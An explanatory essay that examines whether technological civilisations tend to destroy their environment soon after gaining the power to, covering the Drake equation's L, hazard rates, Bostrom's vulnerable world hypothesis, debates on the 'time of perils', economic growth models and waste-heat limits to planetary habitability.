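# Do technological civilisations destroy their environment soon after they become able to? The arguments and the evidence from Earth

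## The claim and the terms it uses

Some astronomers and philosophers hold that a technological civilisation passes through a short dangerous period early on. The period begins when the civilisation gains the power to wreck its own planet and ends when it either reaches lasting safety or fails. The idea took shape around 1960 among astronomers who were starting to search for radio signals from other worlds and needed to know how long the senders would last. Writers on humanity's future later adopted it, thinking of nuclear war, pollution and climate change.

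The astronomers Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice gave a compact version, which appears in Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence*. A civilisation that can communicate over large distances, they wrote, also has the technology to destroy itself, and this is "unfortunately likely universal". Taken by itself, that is a statement about ability. A civilisation that can destroy itself need not do so, and one that eventually will may take a very long time about it. The full claim has three parts:

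1. Technology brings the power to wreck the planet.
2. Civilisations tend to use that power, by intent or by accident.
3. They do so soon after they acquire it.

A civilisation can have the power to destroy its environment and not use it. The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear warheads at each other for decades and never fired them. A civilisation might also destroy its environment long after it becomes able to. If the chance of catastrophe were one in ten million every year, almost every civilisation would destroy itself within a hundred million years, but no century would be noticeably more dangerous than any other.

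A society can have weapons able to destroy its environment without using them, because somebody has to decide to fire. Having the ability is harder to separate from using it in the case of pollution, because a society that burns coal or sells a harmful chemical is already using that ability, often before anyone has realised it exists.

The word "tend" makes this a claim about a population of civilisations, of which we know one member. Frank and Sullivan (2013), in *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective*, argued that it still makes sense to ask about that population. They imagined rerunning Earth's history many times, keeping the runs in which some species, human or not, develops energy-intensive technology, and averaging how long those species last. Such species may well exist on other planets. They calculated that even if only one habitable planet in a million billion ever produces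 one, about a thousand have arisen within one per cent of the distance to the edge of the observable universe.

The meaning of "soon" depends on the timescale. A civilisation that survived for 5,000 years after inventing radio, about as long as written history, would still be short-lived to an astronomer, because a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years.

### Collapse, extinction and loss of habitability

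"Destroys its environment" can refer to very different outcomes. Collapse is a large and lasting loss of population, organisation or technology from which recovery is possible. Extinction is the death of every member of the species. Loss of habitability is a change that leaves the planet unable to support complex life, or any life. Writers on risk also use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers extinction and any permanent loss of most of what a civilisation could have become. A ruined society that could never rebuild would count, even if it had survivors.

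Part of the ranking follows from logic. A civilisation cannot survive its planet becoming unfit for complex life unless some of its members have moved elsewhere, so loss of habitability cannot be more probable than extinction. Extinction cannot be more probable than collapse, because anything that kills everyone also does at least as much damage as a collapse. How much the probabilities differ is an empirical question, but the differences look large. A disaster can cause a collapse just by breaking something a large society depends on, such as its harvests or its trade. To cause extinction, it must also reach people on remote islands and in stocked shelters, and go on killing until too few remain to have children. To end habitability, it must kill organisms much hardier than people. Complex life recovered from the asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago, which released far more energy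 than all the nuclear weapons ever built could. It is therefore much easier to believe that civilisations ruin themselves than that they make their planets uninhabitable.

The first estimate of how long civilisations last already distinguished the end of a civilisation from the end of all life on its planet. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published a paper in *Science* that listed four ways for a civilisation to end: the destruction of all life on its planet, the destruction of its intelligent beings alone, physical or mental degeneration, and a loss of interest in science. He estimated that civilisations last about 6,500 years on average. He also supposed that a habitable planet produces about four technological species in succession, hundreds of millions of years apart, which could not happen if the typical failure sterilised the planet. According to Time magazine's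 report of the paper, some civilisations destroy themselves completely, while others kill off only the higher forms of life, and new civilisations evolve from what is left. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), von Hoerner wrote that the same species gets another chance a while after a smaller failure, but that some other species gets the chance after a severe catastrophe.

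### The Drake equation and L

Von Hoerner's figure mattered because of an equation that the American radio astronomer Frank Drake had written down in the same year. It gives the number *N* of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could hope to receive:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

Here *R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*p the share of stars with planets, and *n*e the number of planets per system that suit life. The next three factors are the shares of those planets on which life arises, then intelligence, then a technology that can communicate. *L* is the average number of years for which such a civilisation can be detected from space.

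Carl Sagan estimated these quantities in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), partly in reply to von Hoerner's pessimism. He assumed that ten stars form each year, that each has one suitable planet, and that life arises on all of these planets, intelligence on a tenth of those with life, and technology on a tenth of those with intelligence. *N* is then *L*, in years, divided by ten. If every civilisation destroyed itself within a hundred years of learning to communicate, the galaxy would hold fewer than ten at any time. If every civilisation avoided self-destruction and lasted more than a hundred million years, it would hold more than ten million. Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent survive, which gave him an average *L* of ten million years and a million civilisations.

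Because *L* is an average, it can be high even if most civilisations destroy themselves soon. In his chapter of Ponnamperuma and Cameron's *Interstellar Communication* (1974), Sagan reached the same ten million years by supposing that about one civilisation in a hundred lasts for a billion years. The other ninety-nine can perish within decades and hardly change the average. Sagan, the optimist in this debate, was therefore close to conceding that most civilisations destroy themselves soon. According to *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), several early supporters of the search, including von Hoerner, thought that as many as 99% of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact.

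*L* measures how long a civilisation stays detectable, which may be shorter or longer than the time until it is destroyed. A civilisation may fall silent because it has lost interest in radio, and its machines may keep producing detectable signs after their builders have died. Frank and Sullivan dropped detection and redefined *L* as the average lifetime of species with energy-intensive technology, which is the quantity that matters here. Early estimates of *L* ranged over several orders of magnitude. Astronomers have since measured how common planets are, but *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) describes *L* as still highly uncertain. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) warns against inferring a small value from human history, since humanity is the only example and may be a poor one, and argues that technology could even outlast the life that gave rise to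 it.

### From radio astronomy to the "time of perils"

Sagan wrote the field's early textbook with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, but their views later diverged. Shklovskii eventually gave up on the search for signals because he thought civilisations destroy themselves too soon to make contact. Sagan came to see self-destruction as a danger that civilisations face while they are young. In the magazine Cosmic Search he called this stage "technological adolescence" and argued that a single message from space would prove that a civilisation can survive it.

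This early discussion focused on nuclear war and treated environmental damage as a secondary concern. In his 1974 chapter, Sagan mentions instruments of ecological catastrophe alongside weapons of mass destruction. In a dream sequence in *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), the last episode of his television series, he finds Earth silent and considers possible causes, including poisoned air and water, ravaged land and an altered climate. He looks up humanity in an encyclopaedia of the galaxy, which puts its chance of surviving a century at less than 1%, and concludes that the cause was nuclear war. Sagan offered no calculation for that figure. Other life on Earth survives in the dream, and he wonders whether the reptiles will evolve intelligence.

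The name now in use, "the time of perils", came later, from Sagan (1994). *Pale blue dot* describes planetary civilisations that invent world-altering devices "in a flash". Some set limits on what may be done and pass safely through the time of perils, and others perish. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar claim about humanity alone in *On What Matters* (2011), calling the next few centuries our most dangerous and decisive period. The term is now used more broadly than Sagan used it. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the time of perils as a period of unusually high existential risk from any source, and cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that it will probably last only a few centuries. A high estimate of the risk in this broader sense may have little to do with environmental destruction.

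### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the great number of places where civilisations might arise and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at lunch in Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. In 1996 the economist Robin Hanson argued that, to explain this lack, there must be one or more steps between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space that almost nothing gets past. He called these steps the Great Filter. Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX* gives the name "Brief Window Hypothesis" to the view that the filter lies just after industrial civilisation, and traces that view to von Hoerner's paper.

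The silence is weak evidence for the claim, because a galaxy in which life almost never starts would be just as quiet. Self-destruction can explain the silence on its own only if it is nearly universal. On Sagan's 1974 figures, even if ninety-nine in a hundred civilisations destroyed themselves, a million would remain to be heard. And even if most civilisations do destroy themselves soon after they become able to, the silence could have another cause.

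Even if self-inflicted disasters explain why we detect no other civilisations, those civilisations need not be extinct. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) considers civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, and are detectable only part of the time. The chance that two such civilisations are active at once is the product of the fractions of time each is active, so if each is active a tenth of the time, both are active a hundredth of the time.

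### The hazard rate

The usual measure of a period's danger is the hazard rate, *h*, which is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet.

In a 1975 paper, von Hoerner calculated how a small chance of war builds up over time. He reasoned that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years and that each changeover upsets the balance between the powers. If each changeover carries a chance *q* of a big war, the chance of at least one war within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^(*t*/7). War becomes more likely than not after about 95 years if *q* is 5%, 46 years if it is 10%, and 14 years if it is 30%. He suspected that the true figure was worse than 10%. Fifty-one years have now passed without such a war. At 10%, the chance of that was a little under one half, so the absence of war is only weak evidence against that figure, but at 30% the chance was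 only about 7%.

Letting the steps shrink from seven years to an instant gives the standard formula. In each short interval d*t*, a fraction *h* d*t* of the civilisations still standing fails. If *h* stays constant, the share *S* that survives for *T* years is

*S*(*T*) = exp(−*hT*)

and the average lifetime is 1/*h*. Take *h* = 0.001, or 0.1% a year, a level of risk that nobody would notice from one year to the next. After 1,000 years the share is exp(−1), about 37%. After 10,000 years it is exp(−10), or about one civilisation in 22,000. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the rate would have to be below one in 1.4 million a year.

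Long survival therefore requires the rate to fall, and to fall fast enough. When *h* changes over time, the sum of all the yearly rates replaces the product *hT*, and a civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if that sum stays finite. If the rate is 0.1% a year for 300 years and then drops to zero, 74% of civilisations survive indefinitely. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every century, about 87% do. A rate that falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed is not enough, because the sum still grows without limit, though slowly.

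The formula has to be applied to one degree of destruction at a time, because a civilisation can collapse many times but go extinct only once. At a collapse rate of 0.1% a year, a civilisation that recovered quickly each time could expect about ten collapses in 10,000 years and still exist at the end. A constant rate also describes pollution poorly, because the danger grows as the pollutant builds up.

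### When the period began for humanity

*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) puts the age of technological society on Earth at about 200 years. The ability to destroy the environment may be more recent, and when it began depends on the kind of damage.

Manufacturers began to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants later found to destroy the ozone layer, around 1930. If the dangerous period began then, it began more than forty years before any chemist knew of the danger. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but the bombs of that year could destroy only cities. The power to bring down civilisation came with the large arsenals of the following decades. Von Hoerner estimated that the world's arsenals in the early 1970s totalled about 40,000 megatons, or ten tons of TNT for every person alive. In the *Cosmos* episode, Sagan put the total for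 all the bombs that fell on cities in the Second World War at two megatons. The power to do harm with carbon dioxide has no comparable starting date. It grew gradually, because the effect depends on how much of the gas has accumulated since people began to burn coal on a large scale.

If damaging a single region counts as destroying the environment, humans became able to do it thousands of years ago, when they began farming. If only making Earth unfit for all complex life counts, they may not be able to do it yet, since nobody is known to have the means.

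How strong survival so far is as evidence depends on the date chosen. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through the years from 1945 to 2026 unharmed is about 44%, compared with about 14% for a period of 200 years.

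## Arguments that the dangerous period exists and that it ends

Humanity's survival so far cannot show whether the danger is growing or shrinking. Writers who believe in a dangerous period therefore argue from how technology and institutions develop, and they have to explain why the hazard rate rises and why it later falls. They have argued for the rise much more fully than for the later fall.

### Power and restraint

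In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan attributed the danger to people having become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise". The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in *The Precipice* (2020), blaming a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology. The argument depends on power growing more steadily than restraint. A society seldom forgets how to build something, so destructive knowledge accumulates, but restraint can be lost when a treaty lapses or a careful government loses office.

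Nuclear weapons fit this description. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities twelve years later, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that strategists widely believe the balance became more stable in the mid-1960s, when each side could count on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack.

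Restraint may have to do more than offset the danger added by new technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* while a safety factor shrinks as (1 + *t*)^−2. The hazard rate is the product of the two, (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2), and its sum over all future time is finite only if *k* is below 1. Some civilisations survive indefinitely if *k* is 0.5, but all of them eventually fail if *k* is 1.5, even though the hazard rate falls every year.

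### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for a world like the present one, in which:

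- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems or protecting things that all countries share, such as the atmosphere;
- people have very varied motives, many of them selfish, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability and gives each a nickname:

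- "Easy nukes" (Type 1): a destructive technology becomes so easy to use that the few people who want to cause mass destruction can do it. If ten million people could each build a bomb able to destroy a city, and one in a hundred thousand wanted to, a hundred people would try.
- "Safe first strike" (Type 2a): a powerful state can devastate civilisation and has an incentive to do so, for instance because whoever attacks first escapes retaliation.
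- "Worse global warming" (Type 2b): a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to devastation.
- "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0): a technology carries a hidden danger, and people who expect it to be beneficial set off a catastrophe by using it. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

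Slow environmental damage belongs mostly to the global warming type. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that people face a rise of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C. The situation would be worse still if fossil fuels were cheaper and more plentiful, or if the gases built up for a long time before anyone noticed an effect. No civilisation chooses its planet's climate sensitivity or its coal deposits. Industrial growth that Earth can tolerate might therefore ruin a civilisation elsewhere, and other planets might tolerate growth that would ruin ours.

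Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Further calculations correctly indicated that it would not. But nine years later, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for a bomb test called Castle Bravo, and the bomb produced 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute to the explosion.

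The hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests. By "devastation" Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is far short of extinction, and a society could recover too quickly for it to count as a collapse. Bostrom also sets no date, so even if the hypothesis is true, the first black ball might be thousands of years away. The hypothesis therefore does not support the claim that civilisations destroy themselves soon after they become able to.

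Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He knows of no human civilisation that its own inventions have destroyed, and attributes this to luck. It is hard to tell whether we have been lucky or the urn contains no black balls. Suppose that people have made a thousand major inventions, none of them black balls. If 0.3% of the balls were black, the chance of drawing no black ball in a thousand draws would be 5%, so a share that large is only just plausible. But at that share, the next thousand draws would have a 95% chance of including a black ball. The past record is therefore compatible with both safety and near-certain disaster, and it is an even weaker guide to the future if later inventions are more dangerous than earlier ones.

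In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability ends when people can afford adequate protection against the technology that created it, or when they lose the ability to use that technology. Otherwise the world stays vulnerable permanently, though it could still avoid disaster by restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, policing much more effectively, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom sees only limited promise in the first two. His hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect danger to rise, but no reason to expect it to fall by itself.

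### How long a civilisation can afford to be in danger

The table gives a civilisation's chance, (1 − *r*)^*N*, of getting through *N* dangerous centuries at a constant risk *r* per century.

| Risk per century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

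The top row uses the round figure that David Thorstad adopts for a pessimistic view in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The middle row is close to the economist Nicholas Stern's much-cited figure of 0.1% a year. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, which would put the risk in the bottom row or below it. A civilisation has an even chance of lasting about three centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but about sixty-nine centuries if it is 1%. Survival is therefore likely only if the dangerous period is short or the risk is modest.

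How long the survivors last depends on how far the risk drops afterwards. If it drops to 1% a century, they last another 10,000 years on average, and if it drops to 0.01%, they last another million.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) considers what these figures imply for spending on safety. He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. If both can expect a long life afterwards, the first should spend a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and may as well enjoy the time left. On his figures, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 extra centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, but only a tenth of one century if the danger lasts fifty centuries.

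### Why a safe era needs an argument of its own

The philosopher Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who think risk is high today usually point to new technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall has to show how people will learn to manage those technologies.

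Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague to do this. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a global catastrophe. Voters may well also reject a government that is much more patient than they are. He considers a factor of twenty far too small to give reducing risk astronomical value, but that is a demanding standard. If risk fell by the same factor, from 20% a century to 1%, the chance of lasting twenty centuries would rise from 1% to 82%, as the table above shows.

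When Thorstad presented his argument online, some readers questioned where the burden of proof lay. Thorstad held that it is unusual for a quantity to climb, then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. Without a specific argument for that path, he would give it very little credence, perhaps less than one in a million. One reader objected that the alternatives look just as strange. The reader argued that risk cannot always have been as high as pessimists say it is now, or humanity would hardly have survived, and that a risk that jumps once and stays high forever is no more natural than one that comes down again. A third participant answered that risk might instead rise and fall repeatedly, or change only in rare, sudden jumps, and that the danger would probably persist either way. The answer depends on whether some process would actually bring the risk down, which nobody can determine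 by comparing the shapes of curves.

### Shulman's list

Shulman, who thinks the danger will probably pass within a few centuries, named several such processes in his reply to an argument for constant risk. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to protect them from pathogens. He thinks countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to withstand the resulting nuclear winter, industry will have short local supply chains that can regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth. He also expects AI systems with the right goals to block hostile ones, and machines to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

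Most of these would help people survive in a ruined environment but do little to prevent the ruin. A country that could grow food indoors might get through a nuclear winter without much loss of life, while the forests outside died. Only the lasting, enforced agreements on the list would clearly protect the planet itself. A civilisation could therefore become very unlikely to go extinct and still go on wrecking its environment.

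Shulman's argument does not require certainty that a safe state will arrive. Suppose that risk is 20% a century for five centuries, then has an even chance of dropping to zero or staying at 20% for good. The chance of surviving a hundred centuries is about 16%, nearly all of it from the case in which safety arrives. Averaging the two cases into a steady 10% risk after the fifth century would instead give about 0.0015%. Shulman credits the method of keeping the cases separate to the climate economist Martin Weitzman. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to consider survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Thorstad accepts that even a small chance of a safe era can matter a great deal, but says that an argument is still needed for that chance.

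Another reader pointed out that survivors are a selected group. If half of all civilisations faced a risk of 20% a century forever and the other half 1%, the average risk would start at 10.5%. After twenty centuries, nearly 99% of the survivors would belong to the safer half, and the average risk among all survivors would be about 1.3%. Risk would be high among young civilisations and low among old ones, as believers in a dangerous period predict, even though no civilisation had become safer. So old civilisations could exist even if the high-risk ones could never become safer.

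### Settlement beyond Earth

Sagan thought that every civilisation has to become spacefaring to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković calls space settlement humanity's only viable prospect for long-term survival.

Settling other planets could let a civilisation survive even if no planet ever became safer. Suppose that in each century a settlement has a 20% chance of ruin and otherwise survives and founds one more. The chance *q* that all the settlements eventually die out then satisfies *q* = 0.2 + 0.8*q*², which gives *q* = 0.25. Such a civilisation would have a 75% chance of lasting indefinitely, whereas one confined to a single planet would almost certainly be gone within fifty centuries. The surviving civilisations would still leave behind a growing number of ruined planets.

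This result assumes that the settlements can survive without Earth and that they fail independently of one another. Thorstad accepts the second assumption for natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But he thinks that most of the danger comes from engineered diseases and hostile AI, which could spread between planets. He grants that settlement might help with the risks from climate change. A warmer or more polluted Earth would not directly harm the air in a habitat on Mars, so settlement is a better defence against environmental ruin than against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

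The time needed to settle space is a bigger obstacle. Ćirković argues that distance would protect a civilisation spread over many light years, because nothing travels faster than light and distant settlements could have years to prepare. Thorstad answers that such a civilisation would take many millennia to develop, too long to shorten the dangerous period. One of his readers thought that Mars could have a self-supporting settlement within about a century, and that the number of settlements, including some on asteroids and in artificial habitats, could then double every century. Thorstad replied that doubling at that rate would produce about a million settlements in twenty centuries, even though the nearest star is more than four light years away. The reader guessed, however, that about ten settlements would be enough to remove nearly all danger from disasters that nobody had aimed at every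 settlement at once. Other writers, including the political scientist Daniel Deudney, argue that settling space would increase the danger, for instance by leading to wars.

### Wealth and the rise-and-fall curve

Some economists believe that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. As people grow richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and have more to lose if their surroundings deteriorate. Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this idea to existential risk in *Existential risk and growth*, using a model in which one part of the economy makes consumer goods and another produces safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later replaced that model with a simpler one.

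In the newer model, technology sets the highest possible level of consumption, *A*, which grows at a constant rate *g*. A planner decides what share *x* of it people actually consume, so that consumption is *C* = *Ax*, and the rest goes on safety. The sacrifice may be money spent on protection or income lost by banning a dangerous process. The hazard rate of existential catastrophe is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

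The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if people sacrifice nothing. The larger β is, the more a given sacrifice reduces the danger, and because β exceeds 1, the first sacrifices achieve the most. Replacing *x* with *C*/*A* shows why β has to be larger than α:

δ = δ̄ *A*^(α − β) *C*^β

If β is larger, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety becomes safer over time. Otherwise it could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

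A society able to buy safety may still choose not to. That choice depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value of one more unit, and if γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. While people are poor, the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rate grows at the rate α*g*. Once they are rich enough for safety to be worth more than the last bit of consumption, *x* begins to fall. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate then falls too, in the long run at the rate

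*g*(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1).

This is fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the rate settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their illustrative example in 1949, when the superpowers first became able to fight a nuclear war, and set today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. With 2% growth, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, the rate peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. The 65% is not a forecast, because they chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see. Their formulas imply that eventually the hazard rate halves about every 170 years, while *x*, the share of potential consumption that people keep, falls by 1.2% a year, or about 70% a century.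 Growth is fast enough that actual consumption still rises.

They also conclude that slower growth is not always safer. An existing technology, such as a stock of nuclear weapons, remains a danger for as long as a society stays at that stage, so moving on sooner reduces the total danger. In their illustration, jumping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Where the danger comes from trying out new technologies, stopping altogether is safest, and the effect of going faster is unclear. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this holds as long as existing technology poses any risk.

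Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a dangerous period that ends, but he has several objections. One is that Aschenbrenner's original model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technologies such as engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer model answers this, because in it technology raises the danger directly. The objection matters less here because, as Thorstad says, consumption does drive climate risk. He thinks the mechanism may be enough to prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20 °C. He also warns that safety research can create new dangers, since a machine for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

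His strongest objection concerns the planner. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country prefers to let others pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their policy results depend on policy being optimal, and cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that finds actual policy is far from optimal. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that rivalry does not fade with wealth, because two countries may each build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a detailed review of the 2020 version, concludes that the paper should not change anyone's views much.

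The model also leaves out how long pollution can last. In the model, the hazard rate depends on current technology and policy, so the danger drops as soon as people pay for safety. But carbon dioxide stays in the air long after people stop emitting it, so a society that waited until it was rich enough to care would still have to live with what it had already released.

### Evidence that would bear on the premises

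Some of these claims are mathematical results, such as that long survival requires a falling hazard rate, or that γ must exceed 1 in the economic model. No observation could overturn them, but whether their assumptions describe real societies is an empirical question.

Researchers could test whether destructive power is spreading by tracking how many people or governments can cause a given amount of damage, and at what cost. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Only nine states had them when Bostrom wrote, more than seventy years after the first bombs. To measure restraint, researchers could compare the delay between discovering a harm and acting effectively against it with the time the harm takes to become irreversible. If that delay grew shorter over a series of cases, it would support Ord's hope that humanity is becoming wiser.

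The economic argument is easier to test on pollution than on extinction. If it is right, emissions should fall in rich countries without a fall in consumption, even counting the emissions from making their imports. If Thorstad's objection about shared benefits is right, these countries will clean up their own rivers and city air long before they cut pollutants that mostly harm other people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their central estimate of γ, 1.5, from macroeconomics. Economists have measured γ from behaviour such as how people save and how much they work, which may be a poor guide to what a government would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

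Engineers could test the prospects for settlement by running a sealed habitat for decades without outside supplies, then checking whether its inhabitants could build a second one.

The premise that safety lasts is the hardest to test. A civilisation that has gone *T* centuries without a catastrophe can be about 95% confident only that the risk is below 3/*T* per century. To show from its record alone that the risk had dropped to 0.01% a century, it would need three million years without one. People in a safe era would have to judge their safety by how well they understood what protected them.

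## Heat and resource limits on growth on one planet

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a civilisation becomes safe by growing richer, and its technology can keep improving forever. A real planet limits growth, though people have often thought the limits were closer than they were. Von Hoerner calculated in 1975 that humanity would run out of food around 2025 even if it farmed all the land on Earth. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) redid his calculation with newer data in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*. They found that existing cropland could feed about 17 billion people at 2012 yields, and about 40 billion if yields kept rising as they had since 1950. Both figures assume that everyone is vegetarian and nobody wastes food.

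Better seeds and fertilisers can raise a limit like that. The limit set by heat is harder to raise, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. A car engine loses most of the energy in its fuel as heat through the exhaust and radiator. The rest moves the car, until air resistance and the brakes turn that energy into heat too. The light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. The planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to become warmer.

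The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if the heat people produced kept growing at the current rate, it would rival the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of about 5% a year. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) starts from Budyko's warning and calculates how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing.

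### The energy-balance calculation

Balbi and Lingam treat the planet as a single surface with one temperature. Sunlight reaches Earth with a strength *S* of about 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, including the night side, that is a quarter as much, or 340. Earth reflects a share *A* of about 30% back into space and absorbs the remaining 238. Technology adds waste heat *Q*, also averaged over the globe. The temperature *T* settles where the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

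(1 − *A*)*S*/4 + *Q* = τσ*T*⁴

The right-hand side is the heat that the surface radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. The constant σ is the same for all bodies, and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which sends some of the heat back down. Without waste heat, the temperature is *T*₀, about 288 kelvin (15 °C). Dividing the equation with waste heat by the one without it removes τ and σ, and the warming Δ*T* is

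Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1]

Humanity's energy use releases about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have emitted have an effect nearly seventy times as large, at 2.7 watts per square metre. But waste heat would remain a problem for a civilisation that had stopped emitting carbon dioxide, for instance by switching to nuclear fusion.

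For 10 K of warming (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius), the temperature has to rise from 288 to 298 K. The fourth power of 298/288 is 1.146, so the planet has to lose 14.6% more heat than before. That is 14.6% of 238, or about 35 watts per square metre, some 870 times today's figure. If energy use grows by a fraction *a* each year, the time needed is

*t* = ln(870)/ln(1 + *a*)

or about 680 years at 1% growth and 300 years at 2.3%, the rate at which energy use doubles every thirty years. The table gives the same calculation for three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

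| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat needed (watts per square metre) | Years from now at 1% growth | Years from now at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 20 | 630 | 270 |
| 10 K | Heat stress in many species | 35 | 680 | 300 |
| 42 K | Planet starts losing its water to space | 172 | 840 | 370 |

Only the last row describes a loss of habitability in the strict sense. It requires five times as much heat as the row above, but at 1% growth a year, that level is reached only 160 years later.

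Balbi and Lingam conclude that energy use growing at around 1% a year makes a planet like Earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They count from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humanity, when people used about a thirtieth as much energy as now. Growth of 1% a year from that level reaches the 6 K threshold after about 970 years and the 42 K threshold after about 1,180, so 1,000 years is a reasonable round figure.

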